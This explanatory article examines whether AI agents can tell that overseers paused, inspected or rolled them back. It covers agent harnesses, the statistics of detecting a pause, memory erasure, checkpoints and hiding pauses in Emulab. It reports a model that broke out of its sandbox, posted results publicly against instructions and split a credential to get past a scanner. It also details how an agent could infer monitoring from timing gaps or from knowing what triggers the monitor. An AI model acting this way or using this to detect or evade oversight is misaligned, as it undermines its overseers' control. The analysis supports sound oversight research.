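# Can an AI agent be paused and inspected without being able to tell?

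## What are pausing and inspecting an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives an observation, acts on it, usually through a software tool, and receives the result, repeating this until the task ends. Some agents now work this way for hours or days with little human attention. The people responsible for an agent, its overseers, can pause it in the middle of a task, which means halting it and later letting it resume from the state it was in. During the pause, they can inspect what it has been doing. Whether the agent could tell afterwards that it had been paused depends on how the loop works and on the agent's retained state, which is everything that carries over from before the pause.

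### The agent loop

Most current agents use a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so a surrounding program, called the harness, does that for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to display the contents of a file. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these cycles.

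Such an agent's apparent memory is mostly text that the harness sends again. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so the server does not have to store it between requests. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change while it works, so whatever it has found out during a task has to be in that text. The text also has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, input and output together. When a conversation grows past a certain size, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Some agents also write notes to files and read them back later.

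A language model computes intermediate results for every token it processes. Recomputing them each time the text is resent would be slow, so the server can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. Bolin notes that reuse requires an exact match from the start of the prompt, which is why Codex appends new material at the end and avoids editing what came before. The cache adds no information to the text, so if the provider deletes it, the model can recompute the results from the text, apart from small rounding differences.

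An agent of this kind therefore retains only its context, its cache and any stored notes. An agent that keeps learning while it works also retains updated parameters, which interruptions can affect.

### Every run already contains gaps

The model computes nothing for an agent's task between calls, such as while the harness waits for a test suite to finish or for a user to answer a question. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this the standby state, as opposed to the active state in which the model processes input and generates text. They point out that the model cannot observe how long a user took to write a message. A user may think for an hour before typing a single line, or paste in a long document within a second. The model can judge the time only from the amount of text that arrives and any explicit mention of time in it.

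Crashes can also cause gaps in an agent's run. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, stores each session's log outside the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last recorded event. The next call to the model can look the same whether the restart came after a second or an hour, unless the context or a later tool result shows the time.

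A pause between two calls is another gap of this kind. It has a different cause, and someone may read the transcript during it, but it does not interrupt any computation inside the model. An overseer can also stop the model halfway through a response. Because the model produces each token from the text so far, it can resume where it stopped.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) cut models off partway through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, inserted new text (an order to answer at once, a request to hurry, or a change to the problem) and let them continue. Performance dropped by up to 60% when a change to the problem arrived late in the reasoning. This is evidence about the effect of the inserted text, not of the halt. With nothing inserted, the model would continue from exactly the text it had already produced, as it does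 after a pause.

Pausing the model usually doesn't stop what is happening around it. A command that the agent started may still be running. Colleagues edit the same files, prices change and login credentials expire. Most of an agent's chances of noticing a pause come from what continues during it.

### Pauses, shutdowns, rollbacks and overrides

A pause and a shutdown can be identical when the agent halts, but they differ in what happens later. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, an operator of Managed Agents can use the session log to reconstruct a whole run at any point. If the operator stops an agent and keeps the log, the stop is therefore a shutdown only if nobody ever resumes the agent.

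Rolling back an agent means resuming it from an earlier state. An overseer who finds that an agent went wrong at step 40 can restart it from the log as it stood after step 39, and the resumed agent will have no record of step 40. But the effects of step 40 on its surroundings may remain. A deleted file stays deleted and a sent email stays sent unless someone reverses those changes too, and the agent may find a file that, according to its log, has not been written yet.

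In an override, someone or something else decides what the agent does. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls this an interruption. For a while, the agent has to follow a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as one that makes it step back from a cliff. In the paper's main example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot then resumes in a different place from where it stopped, so the person has changed its situation as well as halting it.

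In work on web-browsing agents, "interruptible" has another meaning. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) covers users who add to, revise or retract a request while the agent is working. Here the agent fails if it does not notice the change, and across six models, even capable agents often continued with assumptions that the user had already withdrawn.

Software developers mostly encounter pauses as approval steps. In Genkit, a framework for building AI applications, a tool that is about to run a risky command can halt the turn and pass the request to a person, who approves it, rejects it or supplies missing data. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes two ways to continue. The person's answer can become the tool result, which adds a record of the approval to the agent's history, including the approver's address if the developer chooses. Alternatively, the original tool can run again with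 the same input and return its own output. Whether the pause leaves a visible trace in the agent's context therefore depends on how the developer wrote the code that resumes the agent.

### What inspection can consist of

The simplest way to inspect an agent is to read the records the system already keeps. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, an operator of Managed Agents can see which tools an agent called, how often they failed and how long they took, which files the agent wrote, and how it changed its stored memories. These records are stored outside the model, and the operator can read them without pausing the agent, although a pause gives the operator time to read before the agent acts again.

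An overseer with access to the network itself can also read its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. These can hold information that never appears in the text. Most of them disappear after each call, but a developer who has the saved context can run the same model on it again and record them without involving the original agent.

The overseer can also use a saved context to question a copy of the agent. They load the context into a second run of the same model and ask why it deleted a certain file or what it plans to do next. The copy's answers may be wrong or evasive, so they need to be checked against the log. The exchange never enters the original's context. If the overseer questioned the original instead, the questions and answers would be added to its context, giving it a record of the interview.

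Finally, an overseer can make a test change, such as removing an instruction from the context, editing a stored note or altering some activations, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. This can give evidence about causes that reading alone cannot. For example, if the agent stops looking for passwords once a line is removed from its context, that line probably contributed to the behaviour. A test change is an intervention, whereas reading logs or activations is read-only inspection as long as it changes nothing the agent will later use. Interventions on a copy leave the original unchanged. Inspecting the original may leave traces that the model can read, depending on the method.

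### Interruptibility and corrigibility

Researchers call a learning agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it to seek or avoid further interruption. Orseau and Armstrong propose that the agent should learn to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where the agent can press a button to disable its own interruption, which a safely interruptible agent has no reason to do.

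Corrigibility is a broader idea. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the term for a system that cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, despite default incentives to resist. Their abstract appears in *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Corrigibility does not require obedience to everyone. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) allows a model to object to a pause but not to prevent one by illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage.

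Neither definition requires the agent to be unaware of its pauses. An agent can know about every pause and still be corrigible, while one that has not noticed any of its pauses so far might resist the first one it detects.

### A monitor that pauses sessions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model, which was persistent in unwelcome ways. In one evaluation, it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and published the results on a public code repository. In another task, a scanner blocked the model's attempt after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential into two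 pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the complete string never appeared in one place.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards, which now include a monitor that reviews the session as a whole instead of judging each action separately. When the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so it has presumably paused some harmless sessions.

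The post does not say whether the model is told about these pauses. It would be easy to build a harness that inserts a message into the conversation after a pause, as Codex already does when the user changes its permissions partway through, or one that sends the next request as if nothing had happened. The choice matters somewhat with a model like this one, because OpenAI warns that such models can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them.

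### Three claims about noticing

Suppose the monitor halts a session for two hours. The user reads the transcript, finds nothing wrong and lets the agent continue, and the agent finishes its task without mentioning the delay. Observers might conclude that this agent did not notice the pause, that it could not have noticed, or that no agent in its position could have. These claims are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

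"This agent did not notice" is a claim about a single run. The transcript is only weak evidence for it, because an agent may notice a two-hour jump between timestamps and have no reason to mention it.

The claim that an agent could not have noticed a pause is specific to the model it runs on. The jump may be there in the agent's context, but the model may be too weak to infer a pause from it. Wang and colleagues found similar differences between models when they asked them which of two responses had taken longer to generate. When the timestamps contradicted the lengths of the texts, models trained for extended reasoning nearly always judged correctly, but small models were often wrong. To support the claim, a tester would have to ask the agent directly whether it had been paused, over many runs with and without a pause, and find that its answers were no better than guesses. Even then, a stronger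 model might notice the same pause.

The claim that no agent in its position could have noticed the pause is about the information available to the agent. That information includes its retained state and everything it can observe afterwards, including what it could find out by using its tools. If the pause does not change the probabilities of any of this, a more intelligent agent could not detect it either. For example, if two users send the same words with no mention of time, and nothing else differs, no model can work out which of them spent an hour on the message. The claim that no agent could have noticed implies the other two claims, but neither of them implies it. Evidence for it has to come from how the system is built, because any number of agents can fail to notice a clue that was there.

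In the two-hour example, the transcript does not support this last claim. A coding agent can usually print the current time and list when its files last changed, so it could work out that two hours had passed. But it could not tell from the times alone whether someone had been reading its transcript or a server had been down.

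## When is a pause undetectable, and what does the agent's memory change?

If a coding agent's clock is two hours ahead of the last reading in its context, the agent has strong evidence of a delay. A gap of five seconds would be almost useless as evidence of a pause, because a slow network can easily cause one that long. Detection is therefore a matter of degree, and there is a standard statistical way to measure it.

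### Detection as a statistical test

Suppose we run the same task many times, pausing half of the runs at a certain point. For each run, we record the agent's retained state and everything it observes from that point on. The runs will differ even without a pause, because network delays vary and the model picks its words partly at random. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that even with random word choice switched off, rounding in the graphics processors can lead the same model to produce different text. A difference between two single runs therefore doesn't show that one was paused. A pause leaves evidence only if it makes some observations more probable and others less.

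A pause is undetectable if, however the agent acts, the probability distribution of what it observes is the same with the pause as without it. The definition covers every way of acting because the agent chooses what to look at. An agent that never checks the time may see exactly the same things in both cases, even though checking might have revealed the pause.

The total variation distance measures how much the distributions differ. Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose that more than 92 seconds pass between two clock readings in 60% of the runs with a pause and in 40% of the runs without one. If no other event separates the runs better, the distance is 0.2. *A Practical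 Introduction to Benchmarking and Characterization of Quantum Computers* (2024) also interprets the distance as the fraction of results in a very large sample from one distribution that someone would have to change to make the sample fit the other.

The distance sets a limit on guessing. If a pause and no pause are equally likely beforehand, then

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance.

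The best strategy is to answer "pause" whenever the observations are more probable with a pause than without one. Canonne proves that, for any strategy, the rates of false alarms and missed pauses add up to at least 1 minus the distance, and that this strategy reaches that minimum. With even prior odds, the chance of a wrong answer is half that sum, which gives the formula. A distance of 0.2 allows an accuracy of at most 60%, and a distance of 0 allows at most 50%, the same as guessing.

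This is a limit for any guesser, and a particular agent may do much worse, for example by misjudging how variable ordinary delays are.

### An example with a clock

Suppose an agent reads the clock before and after each tool call. Without a pause, the gap between readings follows a normal distribution with an average of 90 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds. A pause adds *d* seconds to the gap, which shifts the distribution by *d* without changing its shape. The agent's best strategy is to answer "pause" whenever the gap exceeds 90 + *d*/2 seconds, the midpoint between the two averages.

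This strategy fails if an ordinary gap is more than *d*/2 seconds above its average, or if a lengthened gap is more than *d*/2 seconds below its own. Since *d*/2 seconds is *d*/20 standard deviations, the agent is right with probability Φ(*d*/20), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *z* standard deviations above its average. This probability is about 60% for a 5-second pause, 84% for a 20-second pause and 99.9% for a 60-second pause.

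The agent can detect pauses more accurately when they are repeated. Suppose the gaps vary independently, and an overseer either lengthens sixteen of them by 5 seconds each or leaves all sixteen alone. When the agent averages the gaps, the random variation partly cancels out, and the standard deviation of the average is 10/√16, or 2.5 seconds. The shift is still 5 seconds, so accuracy rises to Φ(1), about 84%. With 144 such gaps it would reach 99.9%, the same as for a single one-minute pause.

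If an overseer needs a fixed amount of time in total, many short pauses are still harder to detect than one long pause. The agent would almost certainly notice a single pause of eighty seconds. It can reach 84% accuracy if the same eighty seconds are split over sixteen pauses, and only 69% if they are split over sixty-four.

These figures hold only if the agent knows how long a normal gap is. If the overseer has lengthened every gap since the start of the task, the gaps in the agent's records will average 95 seconds and nothing will look unusual. The figures also require the variations in the gaps to be independent. A busy server might slow down all sixteen calls together, and averaging would not remove the shared delay.

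An agent may also be able to estimate a normal gap from the length of its own responses. Wang and colleagues point out that a model generates text at a fairly steady speed, so the number of tokens in a response indicates how long it took to produce. If a response of a certain length normally takes ten seconds and the timestamps around it are a minute apart, something other than generating text took the other fifty seconds. Whether current models make such comparisons has to be tested by experiment.

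### When pauses are rare

Most gaps in an agent's run do not contain a pause, so even odds are unrealistic, though convenient for measuring evidence. Suppose one gap in 1,000 contains a one-minute pause, and ordinary causes such as a busy server add a minute to one in 100 of the others. Among 100,000 gaps, 100 would then contain a pause and about 1,000 would contain an ordinary delay of the same length. A one-minute delay is 100 times as likely in a gap with a pause as in one without. But only about 100 of the 1,100 long gaps contain a pause, so an agent that notices a one-minute delay has about a 9% chance of having been paused.

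The agent in the clock example can still detect a rare pause if it is long, because ordinary gaps almost never run a full minute above average. Suppose again that one gap in 1,000 contains a 60-second pause. To be right as often as possible, the agent should now answer "pause" only if the gap is at least 41.5 seconds above average, instead of 30. It would still catch about 97% of the pauses, with about 17 false alarms per million gaps. If the pauses lasted 5 seconds, a gap would have to be about 141 seconds above average before a pause became the likelier explanation. That is 14 standard deviations, which practically never happens. The agent would then do best to always assume there was no pause, which would make it right 999 times out of 1,000 even though it would detect none of the pauses.

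A monitor like OpenAI's also makes pauses more likely after certain actions. Suppose half of all attempts to get around a restriction lead to a pause. An agent that has just made such an attempt starts with a 50% probability that it was paused, and the same evidence that brought another agent to only 9% brings this one to 99%. An agent that knows what triggers its monitor can therefore judge whether it was paused better than one that has only a clock.

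### Records from before and signals from after

The clock in the example is useful because the agent has two readings. One is in its retained state and the other arrives from outside after the pause, but either can be missing.

| Record from before the pause | Outside signal after the pause | What the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | It can compare them. A long pause stands out, while a short one may be lost among ordinary delays. |
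| Present | Absent | Nothing, however good its memory is. |
| Absent | Present | Little from a clock reading. An explicit notice can still reveal the pause. |
| Absent | Absent | Nothing. |

Suppose an agent is paused for two hours. Its last tool result before the pause is timestamped 14:02, and its next is timestamped 16:04. If the earlier result is still in its context, the agent can calculate the gap. What it can conclude from the gap depends on how long the tool call would normally take and how often other things cause such delays.

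Suppose the agent is working on a proof without tools, and nobody sends it anything after the pause. Its context may contain every line it has written, but it receives nothing new that depends on the time to compare with those lines. If it resumes from exactly the state in which it stopped, the distributions with and without the pause are the same, so a larger context window or a more capable model would not help it detect the pause.

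An agent with no record from before the pause can read the clock, but it doesn't know what time to expect. The reading can still give it some evidence. Suppose the agent knows that, without a pause, it would reach this point in its work at any time between 9:00 and 17:00, all equally likely. A two-hour pause shifts that range to between 11:00 and 19:00. A reading before 11:00 rules out a pause and a reading after 17:00 proves one, but three readings in four fall between those times, where both explanations fit equally well. If a pause is as likely as not, the agent can guess correctly at most 62.5% of the time. If it could have started at any hour of the day or night, the reading no longer helps.

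Knowledge from training can partly replace a record. A model may have a rough idea of when its training data ended, so if it finds that the date is ten years later, it can conclude that a lot of time has passed. But it could not tell whether it had been paused for ten years or had gone unused for ten years before anybody first ran it.

An explicit notice that the session was paused from 14:03 to 16:03 contains both times, so the agent can compare them without any memory of its own. The same goes for an approval that the harness records in the agent's history, as Genkit allows. The more often an overseer sent such notices to agents that had not been paused, the weaker this evidence would be.

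### Erasing the agent's memory

If a clock reading reveals little without an earlier one, an overseer might try to erase the earlier one. Erasing it cannot add to the information about the pause in what the agent keeps. This follows from a result that Canonne calls the data processing inequality. Applying the same procedure to samples from two distributions cannot make the resulting distributions further apart, in total variation distance, than the original ones. The procedure may delete, shorten or summarise, and it may involve chance.

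The effect of deleting details from the agent's memory depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the harness in the clock example deletes the exact times and keeps only a note of whether each gap lasted more than two minutes. For a 5-second pause, the best possible accuracy falls from 60% to 50.2%, barely better than guessing, because gaps with and without the pause nearly always stay under two minutes. For a 60-second pause, it remains at 99.9%, because two minutes is also the cutoff the best strategy uses when it has the exact times.

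The inequality holds only if the procedure is the same with and without a pause. An overseer who erases memory only after a pause creates a new clue. For example, if a harness normally compacts the conversation when the context window is nearly full, an agent whose history is replaced by a summary when the window is only a quarter full can infer that something unusual happened. To avoid this, the harness would have to erase memory on a fixed schedule or at random moments unrelated to pauses. It would then erase memory in every run, including the great majority that are never paused.

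The inequality is also about the best possible guess, which real agents do not always make. Erasing an agent's memory cannot improve its best possible guess, because an agent with a full memory could always act as if it had lost that memory. But erasure can change what the agent actually does. An agent in the middle of a task may have no reason to list the files in its working directory. After erasure, it has to look through them to work out where it was, and it may come across a date it would not otherwise have seen.

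Erasing memory also makes agents worse at their work. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic says the main difficulty with long-running agents is that they work in separate sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's solution was to have one agent set up the project and another work through it step by step, leaving material for the next session. In the version Anthropic describes in a later post on harness design, the first agent turned the specification into a list of tasks, and the second implemented them one feature at a time. An overseer who erases an agent's context brings back the problem these designs are meant to solve.

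The same designs show how much memory an agent can have outside its context. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model create, read, update and delete files that remain available in later sessions, so an overseer who clears only the context erases very little. An agent without a memory tool can still learn about earlier events from the material it works with, such as a half-finished function, a failing test, a draft reply or a colleague's answer to a message the agent doesn't remember sending. Many of these are dated. A thorough erasure would have to include them too, and some are on other people's computers.

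Forgetting can be more effective when the overseer also controls everything the agent can observe. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a principal (the party that assigns a task) who wants to use an AI system that may be pursuing a conflicting goal. The principal can simulate the task in a testing environment and impose imperfect recall on the system, so that it cannot tell whether it is doing the real task or a test. The principal wants to conceal whether the task is real rather than whether time has passed, but the conditions are similar. The system could tell a test from the real task if it remembered how many tests it had taken or saw a difference between the two.

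### Restoring an earlier snapshot

An overseer can restore a snapshot saved before the pause instead of deleting selected memories. The agent's retained state then contains nothing about the pause, but the effects of work it did after the snapshot may remain.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general model of this situation. An agent system has several components, such as the main agent, its conversation history, its tools and its files. A checkpoint (a saved state the system can return to) covers some of them. When an operator restores the checkpoint, the covered components return to their old state. The others may keep their current state or restart from some other point, and the outside world stays as it is. The resulting combination may never have existed in the original run.

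Commercial systems differ in what they save. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps, but not the files the agent has changed. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, also saves the project files, and users can restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, which provides isolated computing environments in the cloud, saves the whole file system and the memory of all running programs, and briefly pauses the environment while copying it. Restoring a checkpoint, even one that covers every component, does not undo payments or changes to mailboxes and remote databases.

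An agent can notice any mismatch between the restored parts and the rest. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit restores a session to an earlier state, after which the model "effectively forgets" the later exchanges. It does not restore data that belongs to the user or the whole application, so an agent that had saved a new preference in the user's profile would find it there with no record of having saved it. File checkpointing in the Claude Agent SDK does the opposite. According to Anthropic's documentation, it returns files to an earlier state but leaves the conversation intact, so the agent may remember creating a file that no longer exists.

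Restoring a snapshot also makes a pause easier to detect from the clock. Suppose the system saves a snapshot at 14:02, the agent works until 14:30, and an overseer then pauses it for two hours. If the agent resumes where it stopped, it finds a two-hour gap. If the overseer restores the snapshot instead, the gap is almost two and a half hours, because the agent's last record is from 14:02.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the outside world using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the language model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent made a transfer, then the system crashed and restored a checkpoint from before the transfer. In all ten trials, the agent paid a second time. It generated a new reference number for what it took to be its first payment, so the bank's duplicate check did not recognise the repetition. In ten trials without a checkpoint, the agent made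 no duplicate payments.

The restored agents evidently acted on their old state. The experiment did not test whether they could have discovered the first payment, which a real bank's statement would have listed. The rollback may therefore have been easy to detect for any agent that looked.

In another part of the study, the agent held a single-use approval for deleting a customer's data. After the agent used the approval, the researchers restored the agent to a state in which it still held the approval and had no memory of using it. When the server checked only the signature, it accepted the approval again in both attempts. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt to reuse one. The rejection is an outside signal that tells the agent someone has already used the approval, and that may well have been the agent itself.

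Protection against repeated actions can make a rollback easier to notice. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restoration, the program would compare each new call with the log. If the agent repeated an earlier payment, it would receive the original response and no second payment would be made, which keeps the rollback hidden. If the agent tried to use a spent credential, it would get a warning first. The warning prevents harm but also reveals to the agent that its memory is incomplete. The researchers have not yet tested an implementation.

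Perhaps future systems will undo more of an agent's effects on the world, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It also points out that many outside effects cannot literally be undone, because the agent does not own the things it has affected. A refund, for example, does not remove the original payment from the bank's records.

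### Inferring a pause that nobody observed

An agent cannot perceive its own pause while it is happening, because it computes nothing during that time. It can only infer the pause afterwards, usually from a trace such as a jump between two clock readings. But an agent could also have good reason to believe in a pause that left it no trace. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described such a case long before language models existed.

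In *Time Without Change* (1969), Shoemaker argues against the view, held by Aristotle and Hume among others, that time cannot pass unless something changes. He imagines a world of three regions. From time to time one of them freezes for exactly a year, and all motion, growth and decay in it stop while people in the other regions look on. When the freeze ends, a beer poured just before it began still has its foam. A man who stopped in the middle of a sentence finishes it, and neither he nor his listeners notice an interruption. The only people in the frozen region who notice anything are those who were looking into another region when the freeze began, because they seem to see saplings there turn into trees in an instant.

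From their records, the inhabitants find that region A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. They calculate that A and B should freeze together every twelfth year, A and C every fifteenth, and B and C every twentieth, and the people in the remaining region confirm it each time. By the same arithmetic, all three regions should freeze together every sixtieth year. Nobody could observe that freeze, because every person and clock would be frozen. Shoemaker claims that the inhabitants would still have good grounds to believe in it.

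Shoemaker considers the obvious reply that the inhabitants' observations fit equally well with a rule that all three regions skip the freeze whenever it would be universal. He answers that the rule without the exception is simpler, and that people should prefer the simpler hypothesis unless they have a reason not to. He then changes the example so that observation can help to decide. Suppose freezes vary in length but always last more than six months, and that people find it harder to move their limbs before each one, for a period that is longer before longer freezes. In some sixtieth year the freezes in the three regions overlap. What anyone can observe allows for a freeze of no more than four months, but the sluggishness beforehand lasted as long as it normally does before a seven-month freeze. A universal freeze would account for the missing months. To deny that it happened, the inhabitants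 would have to invent exceptions to several well-established regularities, just for those years.

It is harder to explain how a universal freeze could end. If nothing changes during the freeze, the world is in the same state at its last moment as at its first, so that state alone cannot restart it. Shoemaker concludes that in such a world, the mere fact that things have stayed the same for a year would have to be able to cause something. He thinks nobody would accept this about the actual world, but he sees no contradiction in it. Warmbrod objects to Shoemaker's argument on other grounds in *Time, change and time without change*. He argues that it is unsound given a plausible account of how people measure time, but that a revised version reaches the same conclusion.

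Neither difficulty applies to a paused agent. Its pause is like the freezing of a single region, because the overseer's clock keeps running and the overseer ends the pause from outside. The agent can learn of its pause more easily than Shoemaker's inhabitants can learn of the freeze in the sixtieth year, because somebody observed the pause and may have left a record.

An agent that reviews other agents' logs might find that each of them stopped for an audit after every hundredth tool call. If the reviewing agent runs on the same system and has made 250 calls, it has good reason to think that it has stopped twice, after its 100th and 200th calls, even if it has no clock and its own context shows no interruption. An agent could reach a similar conclusion from the system's documentation, or from published descriptions of such monitors in its training data.

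An agent can also have strong statistical evidence that it is being paused without being able to identify any particular pause. Suppose that one gap in ten, chosen at random, contains a 5-second pause, and that gaps otherwise vary as in the clock example. The pauses raise the average gap by half a second. Over 10,000 gaps, about a thousand of which would contain pauses, an agent that knows the normal average could tell with about 99% accuracy whether such pauses were taking place. But a particular gap would have to be more than 46 seconds above the normal average before the agent could judge it more likely than not to contain a pause, and there would almost certainly be no gap that long in the whole series.

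Such a belief does not make the individual pause detectable under the formal definition. The agent that has read the other agents' logs would expect a stop after its hundredth call. If the overseer skipped the audit that day, the agent would have the same evidence and be just as confident, but wrong. Its confidence comes entirely from the odds it started with, which the formula sets aside by assuming they are even.

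Shoemaker thinks it could never be sensible to believe that changeless intervals occur in a way nobody could ever discover, because such intervals would add nothing to the best explanation of what people observe. He does not call the supposition meaningless. Likewise, an agent that has seen no other agent pause, has read nothing about monitors and finds nothing odd in its gaps has no reason to think it has been paused, though it may have been paused many times.

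## Can engineers hide a pause from a running system?

Engineers worked on hiding pauses from ordinary software well before there were AI agents to pause. Emulab is a public testbed, developed at the University of Utah, where researchers try out networked software on real computers. *Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab* (Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) describes how a whole network of these machines was halted, saved and restarted while nearly all of this was concealed from the software running on it. This was meant to keep the pauses from affecting researchers' measurements, such as how a program behaves on a slow network.

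Emulab often had more demand than machines, so it took machines away from inactive experiments. This wiped the machines' memory and local disks, and users had to rebuild everything by hand when they returned. *Time-travel in Closed Distributed Systems* (2006), which announced the project, promised that users would be able to leave for the night and find the entire experiment as they had left it. They would also be able to go back to a point before a program failed and watch what happened.

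### What the Emulab team meant by "transparent"

Burtsev and colleagues call a checkpoint transparent if a run with checkpoints looks the same from inside the system as a run without them. The two runs must match in everything the software can measure, including elapsed time, its share of the processor, disk speed and network delays. Engineers had usually used the word for a checkpoint that requires no changes to the software, which is a much weaker condition. Their definition is close to that of an undetectable pause, except that the definition of an undetectable pause compares probability distributions.

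Earlier systems cut the pause to a few milliseconds by copying most of the machine's memory in the background, but the copying slowed down the software. On a network, these systems also held back or replayed messages to keep the saved state consistent, which caused delays and sudden bursts of traffic. The Emulab team instead tried to stop time inside the system during the pause, so that the length of the pause would not matter.

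### Stopping time along with the machines

Each computer in an experiment ran as a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by a program called a hypervisor. Ideally, the hypervisor would stop the whole virtual machine at once from outside, but the team's hypervisor, Xen, made this difficult. A system running on Xen shares some state with the hypervisor for speed, such as real memory addresses and unfinished disk requests. The system has to disconnect from this state before it can be saved, so part of the operating system must keep working during its own checkpoint.

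The team therefore added a thin control layer, which they call a temporal firewall, to the kernel (the core of the operating system). All user programs and most of the kernel are inside the firewall, where time and execution stop together. Only the code needed for the checkpoint, including six kernel threads, keeps running outside it.

The clocks had to stop too, and a system on Xen has several sources of time:

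- the time of day and the time since the machine started
- regular timer signals
- a counter in the processor
- a record of how long the system has been running, waiting or idle

The team froze all of them. The hypervisor stopped updating the times and the record, suspended the timers and restricted access to the counter. A program that had three seconds left to wait when the checkpoint began would still have three seconds left afterward.

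The machines also had to stop together. If one stops early, the others send it data it cannot receive, or wait for data it cannot send. A "stop now" order reaches the machines at slightly different moments, so the team's system can instead announce a stop time shortly in advance, and each machine stops when its own clock reaches that time. To synchronize the clocks, the team used the Network Time Protocol, which is accurate to about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) under ideal conditions on a local network.

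The checkpoint also had to capture the data packets travelling between machines. Emulab imitates a slow link by placing an extra computer, called a delay node, on the link to hold each packet for the required time. Most packets in transit are therefore waiting in a delay node. The team paused these nodes too, saved their queues and adjusted their clocks for the time spent in the checkpoint. The receiving machines had to log only the few packets that were on a cable. Once every machine had finished saving, a single message resumed them all.

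### The errors that remained

The team ran several test programs and took a checkpoint every five seconds. The programs measured these effects:

| Measurement | Normal operation | At a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one round of a loop, normally 20 milliseconds | Within 28 microseconds of normal in 97% of rounds | Off by up to about 80 microseconds |
| Time for a computation, normally 236.6 milliseconds | Within 9 milliseconds of normal in 90% of rounds | Off by up to 27 milliseconds |
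| Gap between packets on a fast network | 18 microseconds on average | 5,801, 816, 399 and 330 microseconds at the first four checkpoints |

The clock error was at most 0.4% of a round. The computation time was off by as much as 11%, which the team attributed to leftover checkpoint work competing for the processor. To check this, they repeated the test without checkpoints while running small administrative jobs on the same physical machine. Listing the contents of a directory slowed the computation by 5 to 7 milliseconds, and one call to Xen's management program slowed it by 130 milliseconds. Something other than a checkpoint could therefore easily have caused a delay of 27 milliseconds.

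The packet gaps were much larger than in normal operation. The first was about 320 times the average, though still less than six thousandths of a second. Burtsev and colleagues attribute the gaps to imperfect clock synchronisation, which meant the machines did not stop and restart at exactly the same moment. The software did not have to resend any packets. In a more realistic test, four machines shared a three-gigabyte file using the BitTorrent program. The transfer rate dipped slightly at each checkpoint, but its general level did not change over 100 seconds of repeated checkpoints.

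These errors come from stopping and restarting, so with frozen clocks they should be about the same after a night-long pause as after a one-second pause. But a long pause could also slow the experiment after it resumed. To free the machines for other users, Emulab had to copy the experiment's data to a server and later copy it back, and it let the experiment resume before all the data was back. In a test with heavy disk use, copying data back while the experiment ran reduced disk throughput by 45% and made the run 19% longer.

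The team acknowledges a "detectable pattern" of spikes at the checkpoints. For an experimenter, it is enough that the spikes are too small to affect the results. Hiding the pauses from the system requires more, because repeated small errors can add up to strong evidence.

### Why the system has to be closed

Freezing a system's clock hides a pause only as long as the system sees no outside evidence of the real time. After a twelve-hour pause, an experiment's clock stays twelve hours behind the rest of the world. If the experiment then saved a file on an outside server, the server would mark the file with a time twelve hours ahead of the experiment's clock.

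Most Emulab experiments are closed systems apart from a few services that Emulab provides, such as file storage and the correct time. The team's solution for these services was a filter that converts timestamps in incoming messages to the experiment's own time, and timestamps in outgoing messages to real time. They built such a filter for the file service, where they knew which commands contain timestamps.

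An outside service may also keep a record of its exchange with the experiment. If the service times out during the pause, its record no longer matches the experiment's. Most of Emulab's services keep no such record, but the event scheduler does, and it also triggers events at set times. Burtsev and colleagues proposed moving the scheduler into the closed system so that it would stop with everything else, but they had not yet done so.

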